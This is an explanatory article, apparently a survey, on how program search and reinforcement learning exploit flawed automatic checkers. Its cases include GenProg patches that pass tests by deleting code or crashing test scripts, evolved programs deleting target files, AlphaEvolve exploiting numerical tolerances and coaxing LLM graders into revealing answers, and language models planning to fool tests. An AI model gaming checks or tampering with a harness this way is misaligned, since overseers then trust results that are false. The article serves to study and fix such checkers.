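# How search and reinforcement learning exploit automatic checkers in program discovery and coding

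## What a checker does and how a search finds its errors

Program discovery is the automated search for computer programs, or for mathematical constructions that a program can build. A machine produces many candidates, and an automatic procedure, the checker, accepts, rejects or scores each one. The checker may be a suite of tests, a formula that computes a score, or software that verifies a formal proof. Researchers also call it an evaluator, a verifier or a grader. It stands in for the intended problem, the one that the people who set the task want solved. When the checker's criteria differ from the intended problem, a search can end with a top-scoring candidate that does not solve the problem.

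### A sorting function that returns nothing

A programmer can test a function that sorts numbers into ascending order by running it and reporting a failure if any number in the output is smaller than the one before it. A correct function passes this test, but so does one that ignores its input and returns an empty list, because an empty list has no two numbers that could be out of order. In a conference keynote, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, Weimer (2013) recalled a trial in which MIT Lincoln Labs gave a faulty sorting program and tests of this sort to GenProg, a system that repairs programs by genetic search. The repaired program always returned an empty output.

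Closing the loophole takes some care. The table shows which of four outputs for the input 3, 1, 2 pass each of four checks. Each check after the first adds a condition to the one on its left.

| Output | In order | Also the same length as the input | Also only numbers from the input | Also each number as often as in the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| 0, 0, 0 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
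| 1, 1, 1 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| 1, 2, 3 | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Only the last column defines sorting. A checker based on an earlier column would catch most ordinary mistakes but accept a degenerate answer. Weimer advised test writers to ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes could pass a given test.

### Two kinds of optimiser

Evolutionary program search keeps a store of programs and improves it over many rounds. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) summarizes the loop of OpenEvolve, an open-source example, in four steps: propose a change, run the result, evaluate it, and select what to keep. For the sorting task, the search would start from the faulty function, alter a few lines, run the new version on the test lists and count the tests it passes. A version that passes many tests goes into the store and becomes a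 starting point for later versions. Current systems use a language model to write the changes, which older systems made at random. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that a search may repeat this cycle hundreds or thousands of times. The paper also adds a step in which a second AI agent reviews the candidates and rejects those that exploit the scoring function.

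The scoring function usually comes from the user. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as deterministic code that runs each program and assigns it a number. The scoring function is part of the harness, the code and machine environment that run a candidate program and record its result. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) explains that in AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system, the harness stays fixed and the search may rewrite only a marked part of the program. The search therefore optimises whatever the harness measures. For example, if the harness counts an empty list as sorted, a program that returns an empty list can score as well as one that returns a sorted list of numbers.

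Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes the model that writes the programs, whereas evolutionary search changes the programs themselves. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open language model. The model receives a problem and writes several answers. The checker accepts or rejects each one, and a training step changes the model's parameters so that accepted answers become more likely and rejected ones less likely. In *Tulu 3* an accepted answer earned 10 points and any other answer 0. The training maximised the average reward minus a penalty of β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the starting model.

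Suppose the model writes eight sorting functions. One sorts correctly, two return an empty list, and five return the numbers out of order. A checker that tests only whether the output is in order gives the first three a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0, so the average reward is 3/8. Many versions of the method subtract this average from each reward, so each accepted function counts for +5/8 in the update and each rejected one for −3/8. The correct function gets the same weight as each function that returns an empty list. Since there are two of those, returning an empty list receives twice as much total reinforcement as sorting correctly.

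### Why selection favours errors of acceptance

A checker makes a false acceptance when it passes, or scores too highly, a candidate that does not solve the intended problem, and a false rejection when it fails a candidate that does. *Tulu 3* describes false rejections on mathematics tests. Models often gave their answer in an unexpected format, and reported scores sometimes rose by up to 10 points when the developers looked for the answer in three ways instead of one.

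False rejections waste effort and can hold a search back, but the search usually gets round them. If the checker rejects a correct program because of its format, the search may later find another correct program in the right format. False acceptances persist because evolutionary search and reinforcement learning both choose candidates by score, which includes any error in a candidate's favour. In evolutionary search the wrongly accepted program becomes a parent, and in reinforcement learning the model writes more programs like it. An error that affects one program in ten thousand would hardly matter to someone checking a single program written in good faith, but a search that tries ten thousand programs and keeps the best may well return the affected one.

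*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested this with realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and structured tool calls. Plain search, a simple form of reinforcement learning and repeated querying of the checker all exploited the bugs, earning high reward with low correctness. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) used a setting where the true reward could be computed exactly. Training against a checker that erred towards acceptance lowered the true reward in every replication run, though not always by a statistically significant amount.

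It is less clear whether reinforcement learning increases the share of accepted answers that are exploits or only preserves it. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) starts from a known result that supports the second possibility. At the optimum of the penalised objective, each answer's probability is its starting probability times a factor that depends only on its reward. Accepted answers receive the same reward, so the ratio between any two of them stays the same. In the sorting example, empty lists would outnumber correct functions two to one both before and after training, although both would become more common.

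Actual training departs from this optimum because a change that helps on one problem also alters the model's answers to others. To measure this effect, Li and colleagues trained a very small model on 64 single-digit multiplications, using a checker that accepted the right product and one wrong answer for each. They varied only how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Wrong answers initially made up 12.8% of accepted answers. After training, they made up 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer and 16.0% when all 64 shared one. The 16.0% average is unreliable because a single collapsed run raised it, and the median run ended below the starting level. But at three times the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. If larger models behave the same way, the exploits to worry about are those that work on many problems, such as returning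 an empty list, which passes an order check on any input.

A rising reward curve does not show whether the model is giving more correct answers or getting more wrong ones accepted. Suppose a checker rejects only wrong answers. At first it accepts 50% of a model's answers, and a fifth of those are wrong, so 40% of all answers are correct. Later it accepts 60%, and two fifths of those are wrong, so reward has risen while correctness has fallen to 36%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that even the complete training record (prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients) cannot show whether the accepted answers are correct. Training uses the checker's verdicts and not the true correctness of the answers, so the record would be the same whether all the accepted answers were right or some were wrong. Telling the two apart requires information from outside the training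 loop, such as an audit of accepted answers or a held-out test, which covers the same task but is never shown to the system during optimisation.

### Goodhart's law and the definition of reward hacking

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. This is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind it. The simplest can occur even when the measure is well designed. Suppose the measured score M is the true quality G plus a random error. Selecting candidates with a high M then favors both high quality and lucky errors. If quality and error are normally distributed with the same spread, a candidate that scores 10 points above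 average has, on average, a true quality only 5 points above average.

That loss is mild, because the highest scorer is still the best bet. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the loss becomes severe when very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, because among the top scores a higher score then goes with lower quality. Program checkers seem closer to this severe case, since their errors can be very large. The empty list, for example, got full marks on the order test.

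Machine learning researchers usually call gaining reward in this way reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They compare policies, meaning rules for choosing actions, by their expected true reward J and their expected reward J′ under an imperfect substitute. The pair of rewards is hackable if some policies π and π′ exist with J′(π) < J′(π′) and J(π) > J(π′), so that switching from π to π′ raises the substitute reward but lowers the true one. For example, a function that always returns nothing scores higher on the order check than one that sorts nine of ten lists correctly, even though theSECOND function is better. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies alike.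 They concede that the definition is strict, arguably too strict, and that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares it with a later, more practical definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which depends on whether the policy that is best by the substitute earns less true reward than the starting policy.

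### Where the gap can lie

Between a passed check and a solved problem there are three places where something can go wrong, and they call for different repairs.

**The stated property differs from the intended one.** A sorting program that always returns an empty list passes a check that its output is in order. Running the check on a million more lists would not help, because an empty list is always in order; the programmer has to state a different property. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers in the field, includes an early example. In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures for walking and scored them by their average ground speed over ten seconds. Tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over, which gave them a high speed for the length of the trial.

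**The check does not establish the stated property.** Suppose the programmer now demands the right property, given in the last column of the table, but tests it on only twenty lists. A function that stores the twenty answers passes. Numerical checks have the same weakness when they sample too few points, or when their tolerance, the error allowed when comparing two values, is too wide. Faulty arithmetic can also make a check pass wrongly. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved control software for braking aircraft on a carrier deck, with low mechanical stress as one aim. Some candidates produced a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero, which earned a perfect score. More test cases or exact arithmetic make such errors less likely. A sound checker, one that never accepts a candidate that violates the stated property, rules them out. But it can't correct a badly chosen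 property. If the property is only that the output is in order, a function that always returns the empty list provably satisfies it.

**The candidate can affect the harness.** A candidate program often runs on the same computer that holds the expected answers, the clock and the code that records the result. A sorting function could delete the file of expected outputs and pass if the comparison treats a missing file as a match. Lehman and colleagues also describe a university tournament in five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, where one evolved player won many games by moving to a square extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include the square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. The remedy is to isolate the harness so that nothing a candidate does can reach it.

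The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. The deleted file, for instance, also depends on a careless comparison.

### Exploits, overfitting and ordinary bugs

An exploit is a candidate that gains its score from a false acceptance. A program can pass its tests and later fail without being an exploit. For example, a sorting function may work on all ordinary lists but run out of memory and crash on a list of ten million numbers. The tests missed this bug, but the function's score doesn't depend on it, because the function would pass the same tests if the bug were fixed. The empty-list function is an exploit because it could not pass without its trick.

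A candidate overfits when it does well on the particular cases used to select it and worse on new cases of the same kind. The function with twenty stored answers is an extreme example, and also an exploit. Milder forms are hard to separate from ordinary bugs, as when a search keeps whichever of several imperfect programs happens to do best on the test lists. New inputs expose overfitting but not every exploit. A function that returns an empty list, for example, would pass an order check on new lists too. A held-out test therefore needs to check something that the visible test left out.

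The three can be hard to distinguish by scores alone. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking by the difference between visible and hidden test results. This measure covers both features that fail to work together and a 2,900-line program that memorised test inputs.

None of these distinctions depends on intention. Random changes to a program have no aim, and an evolutionary search uses no information about the task beyond the score. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that simple learning algorithms found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident, and that training then reinforced it. Recent language models sometimes write out a plan to fool the tests before carrying it out. Such a plan matters a good deal for judging the model and can help people who read its reasoning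 catch the exploit, but the checker's error and the score are the same with or without it.

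## GenProg: program repairs that passed the tests

In 2009, Westley Weimer, ThanhVu Nguyen, Claire Le Goues and Stephanie Forrest presented GenProg, the system that emptied the output of the sorting program. They wanted to fix bugs in existing C programs automatically, with only a test suite to define what counts as a fix. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, recall that this choice was controversial and went against the common research practice of favouring formal specifications. Ordinary software rarely has one, so relying on tests let GenProg work on many real programs. But a patch could pass the tests without fixing the bug, and later studies examined how often that happened.

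### How GenProg searched for a repair

A user gives GenProg a faulty program and a test suite. Some tests fail because of the bug, and the passing tests cover behaviour that a repair must keep. Each candidate is a patch, a list of edits to the program's statements. For each edit, GenProg picks a statement and deletes it, replaces it or inserts another statement before it. When picking, it gives statements that only failing tests run ten times the weight of statements that passing tests also run. It copies any new code from elsewhere in the same program, on the assumption that a program with a mistake in one place often handles the same thing correctly in another.

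The search starts with 40 random patches. GenProg applies each one, runs the originally failing tests and a random tenth of the originally passing ones, and scores the patch by the number of tests passed, counting the originally failing tests double. It then pairs high-scoring patches to exchange edits, adds one more random edit to every patch, and repeats the cycle for up to ten generations. GenProg runs the full suite only on patches with the top score on the sample, and stops when one of them passes.

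In *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (2012), Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues tested GenProg on 105 bugs from eight open-source programs totaling 5.1 million lines of code. They reported repairs for 55 of the bugs, at an average cost of $7.32 in rented computing time. One of these was a Python date bug, in which six tests failed over whether "70" meant 1970 or the year 70. The developers had removed 17 lines of special processing, along with a dictionary and a flag that those lines used. GenProg removed only the 17 lines, which fixed the bug but left an empty dictionary behind. Longer runs produced 318 distinct patches for the 55 bugs. Le Goues and colleagues had not inspected them all, and wrote that developers would have to validate any patch before using it.

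### Plausible patches and correct patches

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) inspected the published patches. They called a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it also removes the bug. GenProg should return only plausible patches, but only 110 of the 414 patches were plausible, and 5 were correct. Of the 55 bugs, 18 had a plausible patch and 2 had a correct one.

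The implausible patches passed because of two faults in the checking. One concerned php, a programming language whose interpreter was among the eight programs. The script that ran php's tests was written in php and ran on the patched interpreter, so a patch that damaged the interpreter could also break the script that should have reported the failure. The harness read only the upper eight bits of the script's exit status. Those bits are zero when a program finishes successfully, but also when it crashes with a memory error, because the operating system records the crash in the lower bits. A patch could therefore pass by crashing the test script. Only 29 of the 196 php patches were plausible.

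The other fault was in the test scripts for libtiff, a library for reading and writing images. Of the 78 scripts, 73 checked only that the program exited with code 0, and did not check the image it produced. For libtiff, 137 of 155 patches were implausible. Together, php and libtiff account for all 304 patches that failed their own test suites.

Most of the 110 plausible patches failed for another reason: 104 of them had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or inserting one return or exit command. Deletion often passes when a single test triggers a bug in a feature that no other test uses, because the program stops failing once the feature is gone. In one libtiff bug, a check against integer overflow raised a false alarm. One test covered this case, but none covered a real overflow. The patches removed the check, which reopened an old security hole that let a remote attacker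 run code. Patches for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed the error in every patch they judged incorrect, so their judgments did not just reflect a preference for the developers' repairs. They also found that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what a program did, so there was no bug to fix. The low count of correct patches partly reflects how hard the benchmark was for a system that can only rearrange existing code, but that difficulty does not explain the high count of reported repairs.

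### Repairing the checks

Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment that scored evolved programs by how closely their output matched target files. After several generations, many plainly broken programs suddenly received perfect scores. One program had deleted the target files, and the scoring code then gave every program full marks. In another project, the score limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to properly improved programs in these cases.

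Qi and colleagues applied the same remedy to the 105-bug benchmark. They corrected the php harness, made the libtiff scripts check the output, and added tests that exposed the known bad patches. They then repeated every run that had produced an incorrect patch. GenProg found 13 new patches, covering two bugs, and all were wrong. After they added two more tests, it found no patches at all. The better checks stopped the false acceptances, but GenProg could not reach correct repairs for most of these bugs. A later system, SPR, could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have built only 3 of those patches.

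The score also gave the search little guidance. For most of the bugs, the unpatched program failed only one test, so a partial repair scored no better than no patch. Selecting for the number of tests passed therefore amounted to trying random edits until one made the program pass that test too.

Because most plausible patches only removed code, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that makes only that kind of change. It forces a condition to be always true or always false, inserts a return, or deletes a statement. It tries these changes in a fixed order on the 500 statements most likely to be involved in the bug, and accepts a patch that passes every test. Kali has fewer than 1,700 candidate patches per bug, while the older tools appear to have tens of thousands. The table compares Kali with GenProg and two related systems: RSRepair, which replaces the genetic search with random search, and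 AE, which searches deterministically. For RSRepair, Qi and colleagues examined only the first five patches for each bug.

| Tool | Bugs attempted | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | (new tool) | 27 | 3 |

Kali ran on the repaired harness and the older tools ran on the faulty one. This difference doesn't seem to explain Kali's results, because repeated runs of GenProg on the repaired harness produced plausible patches for no additional bugs. Kali cannot write new code, yet it did as well as tools that could, so passing these tests was poor evidence of programming ability. Qi and colleagues did not recommend using Kali to fix bugs, but they thought its patches could help locate them, since the patches often changed the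 same line or function as the developer's repair.

### Tests that the search never saw

For large programs, someone has to judge each patch by hand. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) used programs small enough to measure patch quality with a second, independent test suite. The researchers collected 998 faulty versions of six assignments from a first programming course, where the instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. The instructor wrote one suite for each assignment from its description. The researchers generated the other suite with KLEE, an automatic test generator, to cover every branch of the instructor's solution. Each suite had six to ten tests.

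The main experiment used the 778 versions that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. GenProg made 20 attempts to repair each version with the full instructor's suite, and 20 more with each of three smaller samples of that suite. It found at least one patch for 466 versions. Every patch passed all the tests GenProg used, but the median patch passed only 75.0% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7%. RSRepair, which the paper calls by its earlier name TrpAutoRepair, had the same median and a mean of 72.1%. If a program passed most tests before the repair, the tools were as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

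One of the assignments, to return the median of three numbers, shows how this happens. A student's program failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. Using six KLEE tests, GenProg found a patch that returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Only one of those tests (2, 0, 1) has a second number smaller than the first, and its third number happens to be the median, so the patch passes all six. But given 6, 2, 8, the patched program returns 8, while the student's original program correctly returned 6. The original passed six of the instructor's seven tests, and the patched version passed five.

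Larger samples of the instructor's suite led to better patches, but the source of the tests mattered more. Patches that GenProg found with the KLEE suite did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches found with the instructor's suite did on the KLEE tests. Neither trimming unnecessary edits from a patch nor combining several GenProg patches by majority vote reduced overfitting. The students, who saw only how many of the instructor's tests each submission passed, also overfitted. Their final programs did not score significantly better on the held-out tests than the tools' patches did. So overfitting isn't limited to random mutation, although beginners are a low standard for comparison.

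### The designers' reply

In their retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues point out that tests describe only part of what a program should do, and that some program can always pass them and fail on the rest. On this view, if a program passes a sorting test by returning an empty list, the mistake is the tester's. Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2019) titled their talk on GenProg's first decade *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean*. Qi and colleagues argue that a test suite can be good enough for human developers, who understand the program and want a correct repair, but too weak for an automatic search. The libtiff scripts are an example because the library's own developers had written them, as far as Qi and colleagues could tell.

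Untested behaviour may also matter less than it seems. A slide in Weimer's 2013 keynote reads: "Only attackers and bugs care about unspecified, untested behavior." Le Goues and colleagues give an example from openldap, a directory server, where GenProg stopped an attack by removing a loop that handled very large request tags. Its repair limited tags to 127, while the developers' repair did not. But openldap defines only 30 tags, so the two versions behave identically in practice. GenProg's repair would be wrong if repairs had to match the developers' patch, a standard that Le Goues and colleagues consider too strict. The argument has limits, because in the libtiff case the untested behaviour was a defence against attackers.

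How much harm an incorrect patch does also depends on who uses it. GenProg's designers imagined developers reading its patches as suggestions, which might save time even when wrong. Eladawy, Le Goues and Brun tested this with 40 developers in a 2024 study, *Automated Program Repair, What Is It Good For?* According to the retrospective, correct suggestions raised the odds of fixing a bug far more than access to tests alone. Overfitted suggestions lowered the odds, but by less than correct ones raised them. This supports showing such patches to developers if enough of them are correct, but most of GenProg's patches for the 105 bugs were wrong.

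The designers also defend making some deletions without human review. In one trial, GenProg closed a security hole in php by disabling the replacement of single characters in text. When the designers then replayed past traffic to a web server, the share of responses that differed by even one byte was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Losing a rarely used feature may be acceptable if it stops an attack when no operator is available. But removing the feature is different from fixing the bug, and passing a test suite is not enough to show which of the two a repair has done.

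### Patches from language models

Language models can write code that appears nowhere in the faulty program, which removes one of GenProg's main limits. Researchers still mostly use tests to decide whether a patch works. *ComPass* (2026), which presents a method to predict whether a patch is correct, lists overfitting as a significant challenge because developers have to find the bad patches by hand. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) classifies the faulty repairs that language models produce and finds that 16.38% of them passed every test the developers had written. Some faulty repairs handled only one of two cases that the developer had fixed, and others added unnecessary conditions.

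That percentage is a share of the wrong patches. The fraction of plausible patches that are wrong also depends on how often the model is right. If 90 of a model's 100 patches were wrong and the same percentage of those passed, about 15 wrong patches would pass alongside at most 10 correct ones.

Studies of language models also differ in what they count as success. *The Impact of Fine-tuning Large Language Models on Automated Program Repair* (2025) allows ten patches per bug and counts a success if any passes the tests. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) adds a manual check and reports correct repairs separately from plausible ones, which pass the tests but may be wrong. More attempts can raise the number of plausible patches without producing any more correct ones.

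Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, asked whether such uncertainty could change which method wins a comparison. He examined 55,466 candidate patches for 488 bugs in Defects4J, a standard collection of Java bugs. Many had passed the tests, but no one had reviewed them. Nafis calculated the best and worst results each method could have, depending on which unreviewed patches were correct. The existing evidence settled 12 of 16 comparisons between a trained patch selector and simpler methods. Under the usual convention, which counts every unreviewed patch as wrong, the selector would have won all 16. Further evidence settled the other four.

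More testing cannot always show which of two repair methods is better, because tests can prove a patch wrong but not right. Suppose two methods would tie if every unreviewed patch were wrong. Each new failure only moves the comparison closer to that tie, so no number of tests can separate the methods. Nafis used 34.7 hours of computing on tests for one such comparison without settling it. Rerunning the developer's own fix settled it in 0.8 hours by showing that some recorded failures were mistaken.

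Those mistakes were false rejections, and they affected some models more than others. Language models often reproduce the developer's fix exactly, and such a copy should pass if the fix lies within the code the model replaced. Yet the archive recorded 10.7% of these copies as failures. On bugs where GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA, a model specialised in repair, had both produced copies, the rate was 33.5% for GPT-4 and 2.5% for RepairLLaMA. Comparing the two by their recorded test results would therefore have penalised GPT-4 for correct patches.

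## AlphaEvolve: mathematical constructions that fitted the scoring code

AlphaEvolve sometimes found mathematical constructions that scored well only because of rounding, sampling or tolerances in the scoring code. Scoring code often involves these, even for problems that seem well suited to automatic checking because a single example answers part of the question and a computer can examine it directly. One such problem is to find how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. A list of valid positions for 593 spheres in eleven-dimensional space proves that at least 593 fit. Checking that list takes only arithmetic, whereas a test suite only samples what a program does.

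### How AlphaEvolve searches for constructions

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (November 2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner reported trying AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, mostly in analysis, combinatorics and geometry. A language model rewrote programs, and scoring code for each problem rated the mathematical objects that those programs produced.

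Most of the evolved programs were search procedures that tried to improve the best object found so far within a fixed time budget, such as 100 seconds, rather than writing down an object directly. Calls to a language model are slow, but a program the model has written can try millions of objects quickly. Searching this way also makes rare errors in the scoring code more dangerous, because a run of a few thousand programs may test billions of objects.

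According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano told the magazine that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while the team, often working outside its own fields, needed a day or two. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the system has since helped solve problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The constructions usually give a bound on one side only, so an arrangement of 593 spheres, for example, does not show that 594 is impossible.

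### The "cheating phenomenon"

Georgiev and colleagues call it a "cheating phenomenon" when the system exploits a loophole in the set-up instead of finding a genuine solution. Some loopholes arose because the scoring code tested a condition only at separate points when it should hold everywhere, such as a function never being negative. For example, cos(20πx) equals 1 at every multiple of 0.1 but −1 halfway between them. A checker that samples only the multiples of 0.1 finds no negative values and estimates the function's average as 1, although the true average is 0.

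Numerical errors in the scoring code spoiled the project's first experiment. The task was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, scored at the shift with the least overlap. The code estimated the overlap by numerical integration and accepted any function. AlphaEvolve always found a highly irregular function that the integration method measured wrongly, which produced an impossibly high score.

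Mathematicians had proved that the quantity cannot exceed 0.411, so any higher score was recognisably false. But the best known construction reached only 0.37, so a false score of 0.40 would have looked like a discovery. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now restrict the search to step functions, which stay constant over intervals of a fixed width. The overlap of such a function with its shifted copy changes linearly between shifts that are multiples of that width, so a finite calculation gives the exact minimum.

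An unexpected result can also be right. In a problem about polynomials whose roots add up to zero, AlphaEvolve's results suggested that an inequality held for more constants than the team had believed. The team had overlooked that an odd number of real roots adding up to zero cannot all have the same non-zero size, because equal amounts with opposite signs cancel only in pairs. The team proposed two improved inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

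AlphaEvolve also exploited scoring code that relied on cheap language models to answer questions, by finding wordings that made the models reveal hidden answers or abandon their instructions. The remaining weakness, loose comparison of numbers, is easiest to see in a problem about polygons.

### A polygon with almost coincident corners

Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. In a blog post about the project, *math discovery at scale* (2025), Tao describes a version of the scoring code that treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the points in almost the same place, so the code counted their distances as equal.

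A small example shows why such a test passes. Take an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1 and cut off each corner, removing a short length δ from both sides that meet there. The result is a convex hexagon with two vertices near each former corner. From any vertex, the four vertices near the other two corners lie at these distances:

1 − 2δ, √(1 − 3δ + 3δ²), √(1 − 3δ + 3δ²), 1 − δ

The longest and shortest of the four distances differ by exactly δ, which is also the length of the hexagon's shortest sides. If the tolerance is 10⁻⁹ and δ is 10⁻¹⁰, the checker counts all four distances as equal and, by symmetry, does so at every vertex. The hexagon therefore passes as a counterexample to Erdős's question, although it is only a triangle with its corners slightly cut off.

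Georgiev and colleagues fixed the score by scaling every polygon to the same diameter and dividing the error in the four distances by the square of the shortest side. For the hexagon, the table uses a simplified version that omits the scaling and measures the error as the difference between the longest and shortest distances. Lower scores are better.

| Length δ cut off | Four distances from each vertex | Equal within 10⁻⁹? | Error ÷ (shortest side)² |
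|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.800, 0.854, 0.854, 0.900 | no | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.9980, 0.9985, 0.9985, 0.9990 | no | 1,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | all within 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of 1 | yes | 10,000,000,000 |

Under the original test, moving the points closer together turned a failure into a pass. Under the new score it makes the result worse.

The square matters because moving a point slightly sideways barely changes its distance. Two points 0.00001 apart, one directly ahead at distance 1 and the other slightly to the side, differ in distance by only about 0.00000000005, half the square of the gap. Dividing that difference by the gap would give a tiny number, and the search could keep lowering its score by closing the gap. Dividing by the square of the gap instead gives about one half, however small the gap is.

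With the repaired score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex is equidistant from three others, a kind mathematicians had already constructed. It never found one in which every vertex is equidistant from four others. This suggests that the earlier success depended entirely on the tolerance, though it does not settle Erdős's question.

### Exact arithmetic and worst-case scores

The repaired score discourages the trick but cannot prove that two distances are equal. Exact arithmetic can prove this because it uses whole numbers, fractions or formulas instead of rounded decimals, so it needs no tolerance. For the hexagon, an exact checker could compare two of the squared distances, 1 − 4δ + 4δ² and 1 − 3δ + 3δ². These are equal only if δ is 0 or 1, so the checker would reject every such hexagon. Setting the tolerance to zero in ordinary floating-point arithmetic would not give the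 same protection, because that arithmetic keeps only about 16 digits and rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁷ to exactly 1.

Exact checking is slower and sometimes limits which constructions the search can find. For a problem about the signs of functions, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast floating-point checker, which they call leaky, with a slower, more reliable one that used fractions. In another problem, the score was the number of point-line pairs in which the point lay on the line. Rounding makes it impossible to tell whether a point is exactly on a line, so they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. Some arrangements of points and lines cannot exist under that restriction, so the search could not have found them.

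Interval arithmetic represents each quantity by a lower and an upper limit that are certain to enclose the true value, and each calculation widens the limits enough to cover its own rounding error. Suppose rounding can shift each distance in the hexagon by at most 10⁻¹⁵. When δ is 10⁻¹⁰, the shortest and longest distances differ by 100,000 times that amount, so their intervals do not overlap, which proves the distances unequal. If the intervals did overlap, the distances might be equal or might differ by less than the method can detect. Interval arithmetic alone can therefore prove that two quantities differ, but usually not that they are equal.

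For such uncertain cases, Tao recommends conservative scoring, which gives a candidate the worst score consistent with the possible error. If the code calculates 1.30 and the error could be up to 0.05, the candidate gets 1.25. Inaccuracy then lowers the score, so the search gains nothing by increasing it. In the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest shape that can turn a corner in a corridor, the team counted only the parts of the shape that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout the movement.

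Tao reports that, with conservative scoring, the team could let AlphaEvolve choose how finely to divide a function when estimating an integral. The scoring deducts more for a coarser division. Without that deduction, AlphaEvolve could have chosen whichever division produced the error that most inflated its score.

Some tolerances are safe because a theorem accounts for the remaining error. In the problem of touching spheres, the checker added up the overlaps between spheres. This total rarely reaches exactly zero because of rounding, so Georgiev and colleagues accepted totals below about 10⁻²⁰. Simple mathematical results prove that when the total is this small, an exact arrangement exists near the approximate one. The arrangement of 593 spheres in eleven dimensions, one more than the previous record, is therefore valid despite the tolerance.

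They had no such proof for spherical designs, which are sets of points on a sphere chosen so that every polynomial up to a given degree has the same average over the points as over the whole sphere. They accepted any set with an error below 10⁻⁸, and some of the sets improved on published records. They describe these as high-precision candidates and leave a computer-assisted proof that an exact solution lies nearby to future work.

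A checker can also exclude regions where its arithmetic is unreliable. One problem asks for seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius that all touch one another. Nearly parallel cylinders may come closest to each other very far away, where rounding errors can be large, so the team required every contact to lie within a cube with sides of length 100. In a problem about convex polygons hidden among scattered points, the code gave the worst possible score if two points were too close or three were almost in line. Such rules would also reject a genuine solution in the excluded region.

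Researchers can sometimes use a fast checker during the search and a stricter one afterwards. In a problem about the size of polynomials on a circle, the scoring code sampled a limited number of points, and the team tested the finished polynomials on a finer set. This later check can stop a false result from being published. It does not help a search that has already spent its time on exploits, because the fast checker selected the programs throughout the search.

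### A ranking function that could count steps

The mathematician Gergely Bérczi found a different weakness when applying AlphaEvolve to the resolution of singularities. A singularity is a point where a curve, surface or higher-dimensional shape is not smooth, such as where a curve crosses itself. Mathematicians try to remove singularities by repeating an operation called a blow-up, which replaces part of the shape. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, which gives each stage a rank. If every blow-up lowers the rank, and the ranks are of a kind that cannot keep falling forever, such as whole numbers from zero upwards, the process must stop.

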